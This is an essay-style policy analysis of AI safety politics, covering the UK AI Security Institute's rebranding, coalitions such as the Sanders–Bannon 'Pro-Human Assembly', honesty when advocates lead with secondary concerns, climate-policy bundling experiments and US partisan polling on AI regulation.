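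On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, whose subjects include child abuse images, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

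Several groups objected, for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the defence partnership, warning that military use of AI models could itself threaten national security. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants wider use of AI, complained in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute still concentrated on risk, and said it would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute". Criticism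 from opposite sides doesn't make the decision neutral, since a government can disappoint two groups and still favour a third.

Kyle (2025) explained the exclusion in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science committee. The institute would study the most serious risks, while his department dealt with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that the country must not ignore risks from the models themselves, so loss of control remained within the institute's remit.

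The AI Security Institute kept some of its work on society. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including AI that manipulates people and the effects of widespread use on society. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. AI ethics advocates therefore lost less than the institute's new name suggests, but discrimination is not among the six areas.

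The government's aim was not neutral between faster and slower adoption of AI, because it openly hoped that the institute would raise public confidence in the technology and "drive its uptake". The exclusion of "bias or freedom of speech" is at least nonpartisan in form, since it pairs a concern associated with the left with one associated with the right. However, only bias had a place to lose, because the 2023 list of subjects for testing included it and did not mention freedom of speech. People who feared that a safety institute would police speech may even have welcomed the promise that it would not.

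People on most sides could accept Kyle's reasons, since a public body has to specialise and severe harms deserve attention. But he did not apply them evenly. He left bias to other programmes, yet had the institute work on cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse alongside the public bodies that already deal with them. He also did not compare how severe these harms are. Biased software that wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits could do more damage than some of the frauds the institute now studies, and his letter does not show whether officials considered that.

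## Joining AI safety with other political causes

Even advocates who stay silent on every other issue need allies to pass a law. Some think AI safety would do better if it went further and joined forces with unions, parents' groups or the populist left. These alliances differ in how much each member has to endorse.

### Alliances, packages and mergers

| Arrangement | What a member endorses | Example |
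|---|---|---|
| Alliance on one demand | The demand, for any reason | A union and a church both call for a ban on superintelligence |
| Package of demands | Everything on the list, including other members' demands | They campaign together for the ban, a higher minimum wage and age checks for chatbots |
| Merger | A shared explanation from which the demands follow | They treat dangerous AI as one result of unchecked corporate power |

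Suppose Carla fears extinction from AI and thinks a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs. She can join the alliance without giving anything up. Under the package, she has to campaign for a wage policy she considers harmful in return for help with the ban. The merger is even harder for her to accept, because she may think its explanation of the danger is false. If she believes a government laboratory could lose control of AI as easily as a company could, she won't expect curbing corporate power to remove the danger.

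Packages and mergers are both forms of issue bundling. An advocate can join an alliance and still campaign on a single issue, but people who see Carla share a platform with a union leader may assume she agrees with the union about wages.

### Agreeing without shared reasons

Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different moral reasons, is one model for an alliance. Rawls contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a bargain that each side keeps only while it is useful. For example, two armies that sign a truce because neither can win will probably fight again when one grows stronger. An overlapping consensus should last longer because its members believe in the principles they agreed to.

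The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes a less demanding kind of agreement, in which people settle a particular question and leave the theory behind it open. For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species when one values the animals, another the ecosystem and a third God's creation. Sunstein's idea fits AI coalitions better than Rawls's, which concerns the basic institutions of a whole society. But Rawls's contrast between agreement on principle and agreement out of self-interest helps predict which allies will stay. A union that supports a pause in AI development only to protect jobs may leave if the companies guarantee those jobs.

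Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They wanted researchers who study present harms and researchers who study long-term ones to support the same policies without first agreeing on which harms matter more. They thought this made sense when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and action is urgent. One of their precedents is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But a few chosen precedents can't show that unity caused the success, since both governments had their own reasons to sign.

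*AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists policies that AI safety and AI ethics advocates could both support, including independent audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure rules, clear legal liability, and more technical staff for government agencies. Safety advocates would want auditors to look for dangerous abilities and ethics advocates would want them to look for discrimination, but neither group wants companies to audit themselves. Arnold and Toner also point out that the two groups have the same opponents. A manifesto popular in Silicon Valley lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

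Stix and Maas saw several dangers in their own proposal. An agreement may break down when the technology changes, because nobody worked out how far it extended. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which would discourage further argument without producing a law. A certification scheme with named tests would avoid this, but it is harder to agree on.

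The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is close to a pure alliance. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents. A short preamble listed worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so people could sign over any one of them. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would recognise superintelligence. Leaving this out probably attracted more signatures, but legislators would have to settle both questions.

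### Sanders, Bannon and Coxon in Washington

On September 15, 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation post, the Future of Life Institute brought several hundred people to Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly". Curi (2026) reported beforehand in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Coxon would speak in person. The programme also included Sanders, Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the president of a teachers' union, a Catholic archbishop, an evangelical leader and two Hollywood actors.

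Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that speakers at the summit largely wanted stronger safeguards and more human control over AI. Sanders called regulation "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about what the safeguards should be. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, adds that Bannon thought Congress would take too long and called for executive action.

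The main objection to a moratorium concerns China. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium, saying the United States would then "lose the race to China", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Trump made a similar argument. The assembly's two most famous speakers had no common answer to this objection. They could have combined their positions, for instance by using chip controls to press China to sign a treaty, but one would have had to accept negotiations and the other to treat the chip ban as temporary.

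The other speakers had their own priorities. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not give up a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act to get "a bad AI law". Her refusal shows how hard it can be to bargain within a coalition. A campaigner who fears extinction might gladly accept a weaker child safety law in return for a ban on superintelligence, but Garcia has no reason to make that trade.

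The organisers had already written down some shared principles. In March, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a declaration from faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* groups its principles under five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power". It covers children, families, jobs and liberty as well as control, so it resembles a package. But signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, which lets each disregard the ones they dislike. Bannon and a union can both oppose concentrated power while disagreeing about whether a new federal agency would reduce or increase it.

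*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that more than eight in ten American voters supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The survey asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. The results are good evidence that these general ideas are popular, but whether humans should oversee AI is an easy question. The results don't show how voters would choose between Sanders's treaty and Bannon's quarantine.

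Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly supported a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

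The assembly probably didn't prompt the bill, since Sanders and Casar had announced it earlier in September. To turn an alliance's demand into law, the bill's drafters had to define superintelligence and choose an enforcer. They defined superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Someone who signed the 2025 statement because they distrust powerful institutions may not want a new federal department with the power to approve every advanced model.

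The language used to promote the bill also came closer to merging AI safety with other causes than the statement's language had. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a warning that, with humanity's future at stake, "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules. The warning combines concern about extinction with anger at powerful executives. Bannon could have said the same thing, so it need not drive away right-wing populists, though it might put off conservatives who admire the companies.

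### AI safety as a fight against corporate power

Some campaigners on the left want a full merger. The campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, the left-wing mayor of New York City, in the 2025 general election now advises a group called Guardrails Alliance and set out the case in November 2026. The argument in themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Any rule that greatly reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits.
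2. The companies put profit first, so they will resist such rules. This includes Anthropic, which now has public shareholders.
3. AI safety is therefore a fight against corporate power, like those the populist left and the labour movement have led before.
4. The messages and tactics that win such fights are effective and popular, so AI safety advocates should adopt them.

The essay adds that the struggle will last for decades. Laws against other harms, such as AI systems denying people health benefits, would also cut into profits and could make society more resilient to a catastrophe. On this view, people who campaign for those laws are also working on AI safety.

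The first premise is plausible for a pause, which would stop companies from selling what they most want to build. It is weaker for testing rules, whose fixed costs can protect large companies from smaller rivals. The second premise underrates how willing a company might be to accept a rule that also binds its competitors. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, though the essay would treat such calls with suspicion. It dismissively calls a bill that Anthropic circulated "milquetoast".

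The larger difficulty is that even if every effective safety rule reduces profits, it does not follow that everything that reduces profits makes AI safer. A special tax on chatbot subscriptions would cost the companies money but might not affect the most dangerous research. People like Carla can therefore agree that companies will be their main opponents without agreeing that corporate power is the underlying cause of the danger. This would let them use the populists' tactics without merging the two causes.

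Some writers go further and want to make AI part of a party's programme. McKibben (2026), in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, urges a Democratic politician to build a campaign on unease about both AI and global warming. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026) asks whether Democrats will embrace an "AI-fueled economic populism". A reader of Transformer objects that "a purely lefty movement is not going to move a right wing administration". The reader thinks the populist right would respond to the risks of mass unemployment and extinction if campaigners framed them around its own priorities, but not if they seemed like the latest part of a left-wing "omnicause".

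Progressive groups can also pressure candidates on AI safety without a full merger between the two movements. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026, Semafor) reported that Guardrails Action had threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. A candidate could meet that demand without adopting the rest of the left's programme.

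### Everyday concerns as a way in

Transformer makes a different case for combining causes. It keeps extinction as the main concern but uses other worries to bring people to it. In its example of an Ohio family, the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the student daughter wants to drop out and work in construction. None of the family would go to a protest about superintelligence, but each might join a campaign about an issue that affects them, meet people who worry about loss of control, and come to see that risk as an extension of their own concern.

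The article gives some evidence that campaigning on extinction alone attracts few people. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these issues as symptoms of one underlying problem, a group of unaccountable investors and executives seeking great power.

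The polling and the turnout both predate Coxon's post, so the risk of extinction may mobilise more people now. They also show only that everyday concerns mobilise people. For the argument to hold, those people must also start to care about larger risks, and the laws they win must address those risks. The article gives little evidence for either. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines suggest that worry about one kind of harm need not displace worry about another, but they did not test whether people who worry about everyday harms come to worry about extinction.

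Leicht fears that the second step will fail and that the resulting laws will leave out the larger risks. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on at the time of the assembly, shows how this could happen. NPR describes the bill as a response to voters' anxiety about AI, but it would protect people only from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. A legislator could vote for it and tell worried constituents that Congress had acted. The family in Ohio would benefit from lower bills, but the bill would do nothing about loss of control.

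McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, that organised groups will decide what those laws include, and that the laws will omit AI safety advocates' concerns if the advocates stay out of those groups. Whether he or Leicht is right depends partly on the deal. Advocates who get an incident-reporting rule into a data centre bill will still have the rule if their allies lose interest, while those who help to pass the bill in return for future support have only a promise. In *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, a reply to a critic, Leicht says he objects to building and incubating ordinary people's involvement as a strategy, not to their getting involved.

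Another complaint is that some allies don't think AI is very powerful. Arnold and Toner report that AI ethics advocates have dismissed existential fears as "end-of-days hype". A campaigner who says AI is an overpriced failure and one who says it may soon escape human control can both oppose a data centre, but they will find it harder to write a joint leaflet. A reader who sees both messages from one movement may believe neither. The sceptic also has no reason to support rules for abilities they think will never exist.

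Disagreement about how capable AI is would be a serious problem for a merger but a much smaller one for an alliance. Someone who thinks a company is lying about its model's capabilities has good reason to demand an independent test, and so does someone who believes the company and is afraid. They don't have to agree on what the test will find. Now that models are solving famous mathematical problems and breaking into real computer systems, sceptics who deny that AI is capable at all will be harder to defend as spokespeople.

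### Experiments on bundling climate policy

No well-known experiment has tested whether adding other causes helps or harms support for AI safety laws. The nearest evidence comes from climate policy, where American progressives proposed a Green New Deal that combined clean energy with jobs, wages and housing.

Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested this approach in *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US* (2020). They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages whose parts vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each part raises or lowers support. Climate packages became more popular when they included social and economic programmes such as affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

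That is an average, and a higher average doesn't refute the fear of polarisation. A coalition that needs both parties has to check support within each. As an invented example, suppose half of the people surveyed are Democrats and half are Republicans, and a climate plan has the support of 80% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans, or 60% overall. If adding a job guarantee raises support to 92% among Democrats and lowers it to 34% among Republicans, overall support rises to 63%, but the gap between the parties grows from 40 points to 58.

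Opinion can also change once opponents start to campaign. In a December 2018 survey of American voters that described the Green New Deal without naming the politicians who supported it, 64% of Republicans were in favour. Abel Gustafson and colleagues reported in *The Development of Partisan Polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019) that Republican support had fallen markedly by April 2019, as more Republicans heard about the plan. Those who often watched Fox News had heard more about it and were more opposed to it. An experiment that describes a package in neutral language measures something like opinion before opponents campaign, but legislators have to vote after the campaign has begun.

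*Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) later examined real policies in Canada and Switzerland, where the government returned carbon tax revenue to residents. The researchers surveyed people in both countries, questioning the same Canadians five times, before and after the policy began. Many people in both countries did not know about the rebates or underestimated them. Telling people how much they really received raised support modestly in Switzerland but may have lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Adding a benefit to a policy therefore can't win over people who don't notice the benefit, and party loyalty can outweigh it for those who do.

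These studies changed what people would get from a policy, and changing only the reasons given for it seems to do less. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* (2016) that Americans were no more supportive when they read about economic or health benefits instead of the usual climate risks. If this holds for AI, a union will care more about a clause that protects its members than about a speech connecting superintelligence to jobs.

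It is risky to apply these results to AI. Climate change had divided the parties long before the experiments, so a climate campaign that added a minimum wage had few Republican supporters left to lose, whereas AI safety still has prominent supporters in both parties. Climate policies also impose visible costs, such as higher fuel prices, and housing or wage policies can compensate people for them. Most voters would hardly notice a delayed AI model. The experiments also measured support for whole packages, so they can't show whether the climate measures would survive bargaining over a real bill, which is Leicht's main worry about AI safety measures.

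In 2022 US Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which combined clean energy subsidies with health care and tax measures, without any Republican votes. They used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In 2025, after regaining power, Republicans ended many of the subsidies ahead of schedule. A ban on superintelligence is not mainly a matter of taxes and spending, so it probably couldn't use that procedure and would need 60 votes in the Senate. Combining the ban with causes that appeal to only one party would therefore be of limited use.

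### Leading with a concern one does not hold foremost

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His remark raises the question of whether advocates who mainly fear extinction are being honest when they talk to people about jobs or children.

Like stealth advocates, campaigners can mislead people without saying anything false. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the example of a teacher whose reference for a philosophy student mentions only his good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because they expect the teacher to mention what matters most. For the same reason, people who hear an AI safety group talk only about jobs may conclude that it cares most about jobs.

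Suppose Dana, who fears extinction above all, asks a warehouse workers' union to support a bill that would pause the training of the largest AI models. She could say several things:

- "AI could take many of your jobs, and this bill would slow it down." This is honest if she believes both parts. People usually talk to an audience about what affects it.
- "I'm here because of your jobs." This is false, or at best a small part of the truth.
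- "This bill will save your jobs." If the robots in the warehouse run on small models that the bill doesn't cover, she is misleading the workers about what they would get.

Only the last two are clearly deceptive. The first could become deceptive if a worker asked Dana what worries her most and she avoided the question. A reasonable test is whether the listeners would probably decide differently if they knew what she had left out, and whether she is relying on them not to find out. By this test, her motives matter least in an alliance on one demand, since the workers get the same pause whatever her reasons are. They matter more in a package, because if the bill also contained a retraining fund that Dana would trade away for a stricter pause, the workers would want to know that before making her their negotiator. In a merger, she would be claiming to believe a whole explanation of the danger,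 which would be dishonest if she didn't.

Groups on both sides of the dispute have led with secondary concerns in their advertising. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal bill that offered real safety gains in return for preempting many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group linked to Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the bill. By Leicht's account, the advertisements did not mention its safety merits and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. The group may sincerely have thought that the harm from preemption outweighed the safety gains. But viewers would assume that a safety group thought the bill was bad for safety, and some might have judged it differently if they had known about those gains.

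*Consider supporting Alex Bores* says that Leading the Future, the industry network, opposed Bores because of his work on AI safety but left the subject out of its attack advertisements. The writer supports Bores and so has a reason to present his opponents badly. If the claim is accurate, the network did much the same thing as the safety group, because it gave voters reasons to reject Bores that were not its own reason for spending the money. Few people expect an attack advertisement to be balanced, so the omission is less misleading than it would be in a library leaflet. It still deprives voters of the fact that would best help them judge who is trying to persuade them.

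Cross-party alliances face a similar charge. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article aimed at conservatives, accuses effective altruists of creating Humans First and recruiting right-wing figures to hide their role. Bannon may be sincere in wanting limits on AI, and an alliance is not fake just because someone organised it. But a conservative who joined because the group seemed to be run by conservatives could fairly complain if its founders had hidden who they were.

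*The current AI strategic landscape* calls for a movement that engages everyone, but it rejects pretending to be conservative in order to build one. Dana could take the same approach by telling the workers, "What frightens me most is that we could lose control of this technology, but I think you're right about jobs, and this bill would help with both." Some of them might find her fear far-fetched and stop listening. But Alfour reports that ControlAI won over British lawmakers by cold-emailing them and then telling them plainly about extinction, so being candid from the start doesn't necessarily end the conversation.

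## How AI regulation becomes a party question

Sanders and Bannon can campaign for the same ban partly because voters don't yet associate the issue with either American party. If that changes, some voters will judge the policy by who supports it, and legislators from the other party will risk angering their own side if they vote for it. Advocates who want AI laws to outlast one election therefore need to know what makes an issue partisan, how partisan AI regulation already is, and whether becoming more partisan would hurt them as much as many of them fear.

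### Four triggers

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied early American state laws on AI to find out what divides the parties on a new issue. They identified four "partisan triggers", and the table gives examples of each from their study.

| Trigger | Kept the parties together | Divided them |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Software that nobody can inspect | Racial bias |
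| Which policy tool they propose | Telling people that a company is using AI | Reporting data to the government |
| Who takes part | Academics, and established industries that AI threatens | Business groups on one side, civil rights groups on the other |
| Which policy area it falls under | Government use of technology | Insurance pricing |

In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. About two-thirds of the respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

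Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate AI and about the risks of some of its uses. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but on self-driving cars the parties were close, with 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans holding that view. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies, but both parties ranked academics second among the people to consult about AI's ethical effects.

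Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and they did so before ChatGPT existed, so the survey is a poor guide to what legislators think now. It is more useful as a record of which disagreements existed before most voters had heard much about AI.

The rest of the evidence comes from four cases of state legislation. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties. It required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. It carried no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

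In Colorado in 2021, insurers and chambers of commerce testified against a law on discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The vote split along party lines. In 2022, six academics supported restrictions on facial recognition in schools and policing, and only two witnesses opposed them. That law passed with some Republican votes, including some from legislators who had opposed the insurance law. The two debates differed in too many ways to tell which difference contributed most to the party split.

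### How an Idaho bill won every vote

The fourth case is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing an accused person before trial. Courts can use these estimates to rely less on cash bail, in which the accused pays money, often through a bail company, to stay free until trial.

Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that each tool was free from bias. One Republican legislator denied that the bias existed. A representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the bail system was the real source of unfairness and that the danger from software was speculative.

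The supporters then redefined the problem as a lack of transparency. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, said legislators needed at least to "see inside the black box". An ally told the committee that transparency was worth having whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, legislators removed the requirement to prove that a tool was unbiased. The final version gave the public access to the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets.

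That ally was the head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, and he had helped to draft the bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want the software regulated. Republican legislators, who would normally hear from businesses opposing a new rule, were hearing from an industry group that supported it.

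The supporters also connected the bill to a different policy area. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over software that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill when it seemed to be about criminal justice but could now see it as a limit on government use of AI. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

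Jacobson and her colleagues call this last move "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the network of legislators, agencies, interest groups and experts who deal with one area, such as education or insurance. A new subject like AI could belong to several subsystems, so supporters of an AI law can look for the one where the parties fight least. In Colorado, supporters of the facial recognition law combined schools with policing, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

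One drawback of the method is that people who supported the Idaho bill because they feared racial bias got a weaker law than they had asked for. Jacobson and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties vote for the same mild rule for incompatible reasons. A Republican may support a disclosure rule because it implies that the state approves of the technology, while a Democrat may see it as the first step towards a stricter law. They can then disagree about the next step, as some did in Illinois.

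The study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that party conflict blocked. Its lessons for AI safety are also inferences, since none of the four laws was about extinction. Loss of control is a new problem on which neither party has a traditional position, which may help explain why both Cruz and Sanders could express alarm about it. But many Republicans who share Sanders's fear would probably object to the new federal department and prison sentences in his bill.

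### From specialists to party leaders

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a larger version of this change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Specialists usually run the policy in their area and change it gradually. Occasionally a crisis, or a new way of describing the subject, attracts presidents, party leaders and the national press, who don't defer to the specialists. Policy may then change greatly within a few years.

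American nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s a small group of officials, legislators and companies promoted it as cheap and modern, and few outsiders took part. Critics later drew attention to its dangers and took their objections to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. By the end of the 1970s, utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

AI regulation seems to have become a party question in the same way in 2026, with Coxon's resignation and the election campaign. AI safety advocates who want a ban on superintelligence need the issue to reach beyond specialists, who rarely adopt anything so drastic. But advocates who want better testing standards might have got them more easily from a committee that drew little public attention.

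A breakout would not necessarily divide the parties, and Republican leaders have sent mixed signals about AI. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Trump administration also removed "safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute. But by June 2026, some White House officials were considering a formal safety review for the most advanced models.

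### Experiments on party cues

A party cue tells people which party or politician supports a policy. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Without cues, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they followed their party, even if they would otherwise have disliked the programme. They tended to say that they had based their opinion on the programme's details.

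Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran a similar test in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he supported.

Cues can also affect how people respond to arguments. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this with oil drilling and immigration in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). Participants tended to side with the stronger argument when told that the parties were only moderately divided. When told that the parties were far apart, they sided with their own party whichever argument was stronger, and became more confident in their opinions.

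A voter who has no time to read a bill may reasonably follow the cues of a party that usually shares their values. But the third experiment suggests that if the parties took firm opposite positions on AI, good evidence of danger or safety might change fewer minds.

All three experiments used issues on which the parties had known positions or a long history of conflict. Party cues may have more influence on opinions about AI, because many people know little about it, or less influence while politicians within each party disagree.

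### Where American opinion stands

Concern about AI is roughly equal in the two parties, at least on one measure. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. But concern among Republicans had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021, so the match may be temporary.

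Newer surveys suggest that Democrats are now somewhat more worried. The table compares that survey with three from 2026: the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines*. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in showing that regulation is popular.

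| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| Companies should have to test the most powerful models before release | AIPI, June 2026 | 72% | 72% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
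| More powerful AI should be illegal until research proves it safe (the alternative was no regulation) | AIPI, June 2026 | 73% | 56% |
| The United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |

Most people in both parties want rules. Even on Annenberg's question, where the gap is 22 points, almost equal shares of Democrats (8%) and Republicans (9%) said the government had done too much. But 31% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing approval of a Republican administration.

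Some accounts exaggerate how much the parties agree. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says Democrats and Republicans want more regulation "in roughly equal measure", but the spring 2026 Annenberg survey it covers found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted it.

AIPI's poll results fit the idea that stronger regulatory tools divide the parties more. When the choice was between guardrails and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose guardrails. When AIPI offered a temporary ban instead of guardrails, the gap grew from 5 points to 17. AIPI questioned only about 350 people from each party, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance, but the 17-point gap probably isn't.

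Democrats and Republicans don't differ much over which level of government should write AI rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 15% of each party wanted the states to take the lead, and most of the others either chose the federal government or weren't sure. The parties don't differ much over the role of companies either. In AIPI's poll, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred safety standards led by the government to standards led by the industry. The claim that the parties agree on the need for rules and differ only over who should write them is therefore only partly right.

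Republicans and Democrats do differ over which governments they trust to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so, according to Anderson and Bishop, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. Majorities of both parties distrusted China. Trump had returned to office two months earlier, so part of the gap between the parties may reflect who was president. Annenberg also asked in the spring of 2026 whether Trump or Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, would have handled various issues better. ScienceBlog reports a 65-point gap between the parties on AI regulation, the smallest for any issue in the survey.

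The size of the party gap on international cooperation depends on how the question is worded. The Fox News poll asked people to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and found a gap of about 20 points. AIPI asked whether people supported shared safety standards, compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gave arguments for and against. Support was 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. AIPI's result could somewhat reassure an advocate of a treaty with China, but an opponent in Congress would describe the choice in words closer to Fox's.

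Responses to two other AIPI questions may reflect a party cue. For one, respondents were first told that the federal government was already working with companies to test models, and 65% of Republicans supported this compared with 56% of Democrats. For the other, about a bill in Congress that would require tests, there was no gap between the parties. Republicans may like testing more, and Democrats less, when they associate it with Trump's administration. But the questions also differed in other ways, so confirming this would require an experiment that changed only the sponsor.

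### Two networks with arms in both parties

The midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether campaigners can keep AI out of party conflict by supporting candidates from both parties. The AI safety network Public First ran Defending Our Values for Republican candidates, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and a bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the network planned to send candidates a questionnaire on subjects such as transparency, child protection and whistleblowers. Asking every candidate the same questions treats the parties alike, though the network was never neutral about regulation.

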